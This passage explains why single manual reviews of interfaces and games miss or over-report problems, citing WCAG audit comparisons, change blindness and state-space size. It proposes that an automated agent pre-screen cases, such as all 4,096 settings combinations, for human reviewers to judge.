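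A single expert can report too many issues or too few. Roselli (2023), in *Comparing Manual and Free Automated WCAG Reviews*, found almost seven and a half times as many accessibility issues by hand as the best free tool did. Nobody checked the manual review, and Roselli notes that a second reader often removes three or four issues.

People also overlook changes, particularly when something interrupts their view between the old picture and the new one. Psychologists call this change blindness. A reviewer scrolling from one screenshot to the next may not notice that a small icon has disappeared, but a pixel comparison with a suitable tolerance will report it every time. Users can miss their own mistakes too. A customer may leave a required field blank and then say that the form was easy. The FDA therefore recommends judging success on critical tasks by observation and not only by participants'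 opinions.

One session also covers few of a program's states. The designers in Gao and colleagues' study spent about 55 seconds on each pair of sites and clicked on about three elements. A settings page with 12 on/off switches has 4,096 combinations, and checking each for ten seconds would take more than 11 hours. Even a skilled player can miss a fault in a game, because someone who knows the best route may never enter the room with the missing floor.

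An agent can make better use of a person's time by preparing what the person will judge. For the settings page, a script could run all 4,096 combinations, discard visual duplicates, and send a reviewer the few that remain. For a game, the agent could confirm that the keys respond and the exit is reachable, then ask several people who have never seen the game to play from the beginning while someone watches where they get stuck.
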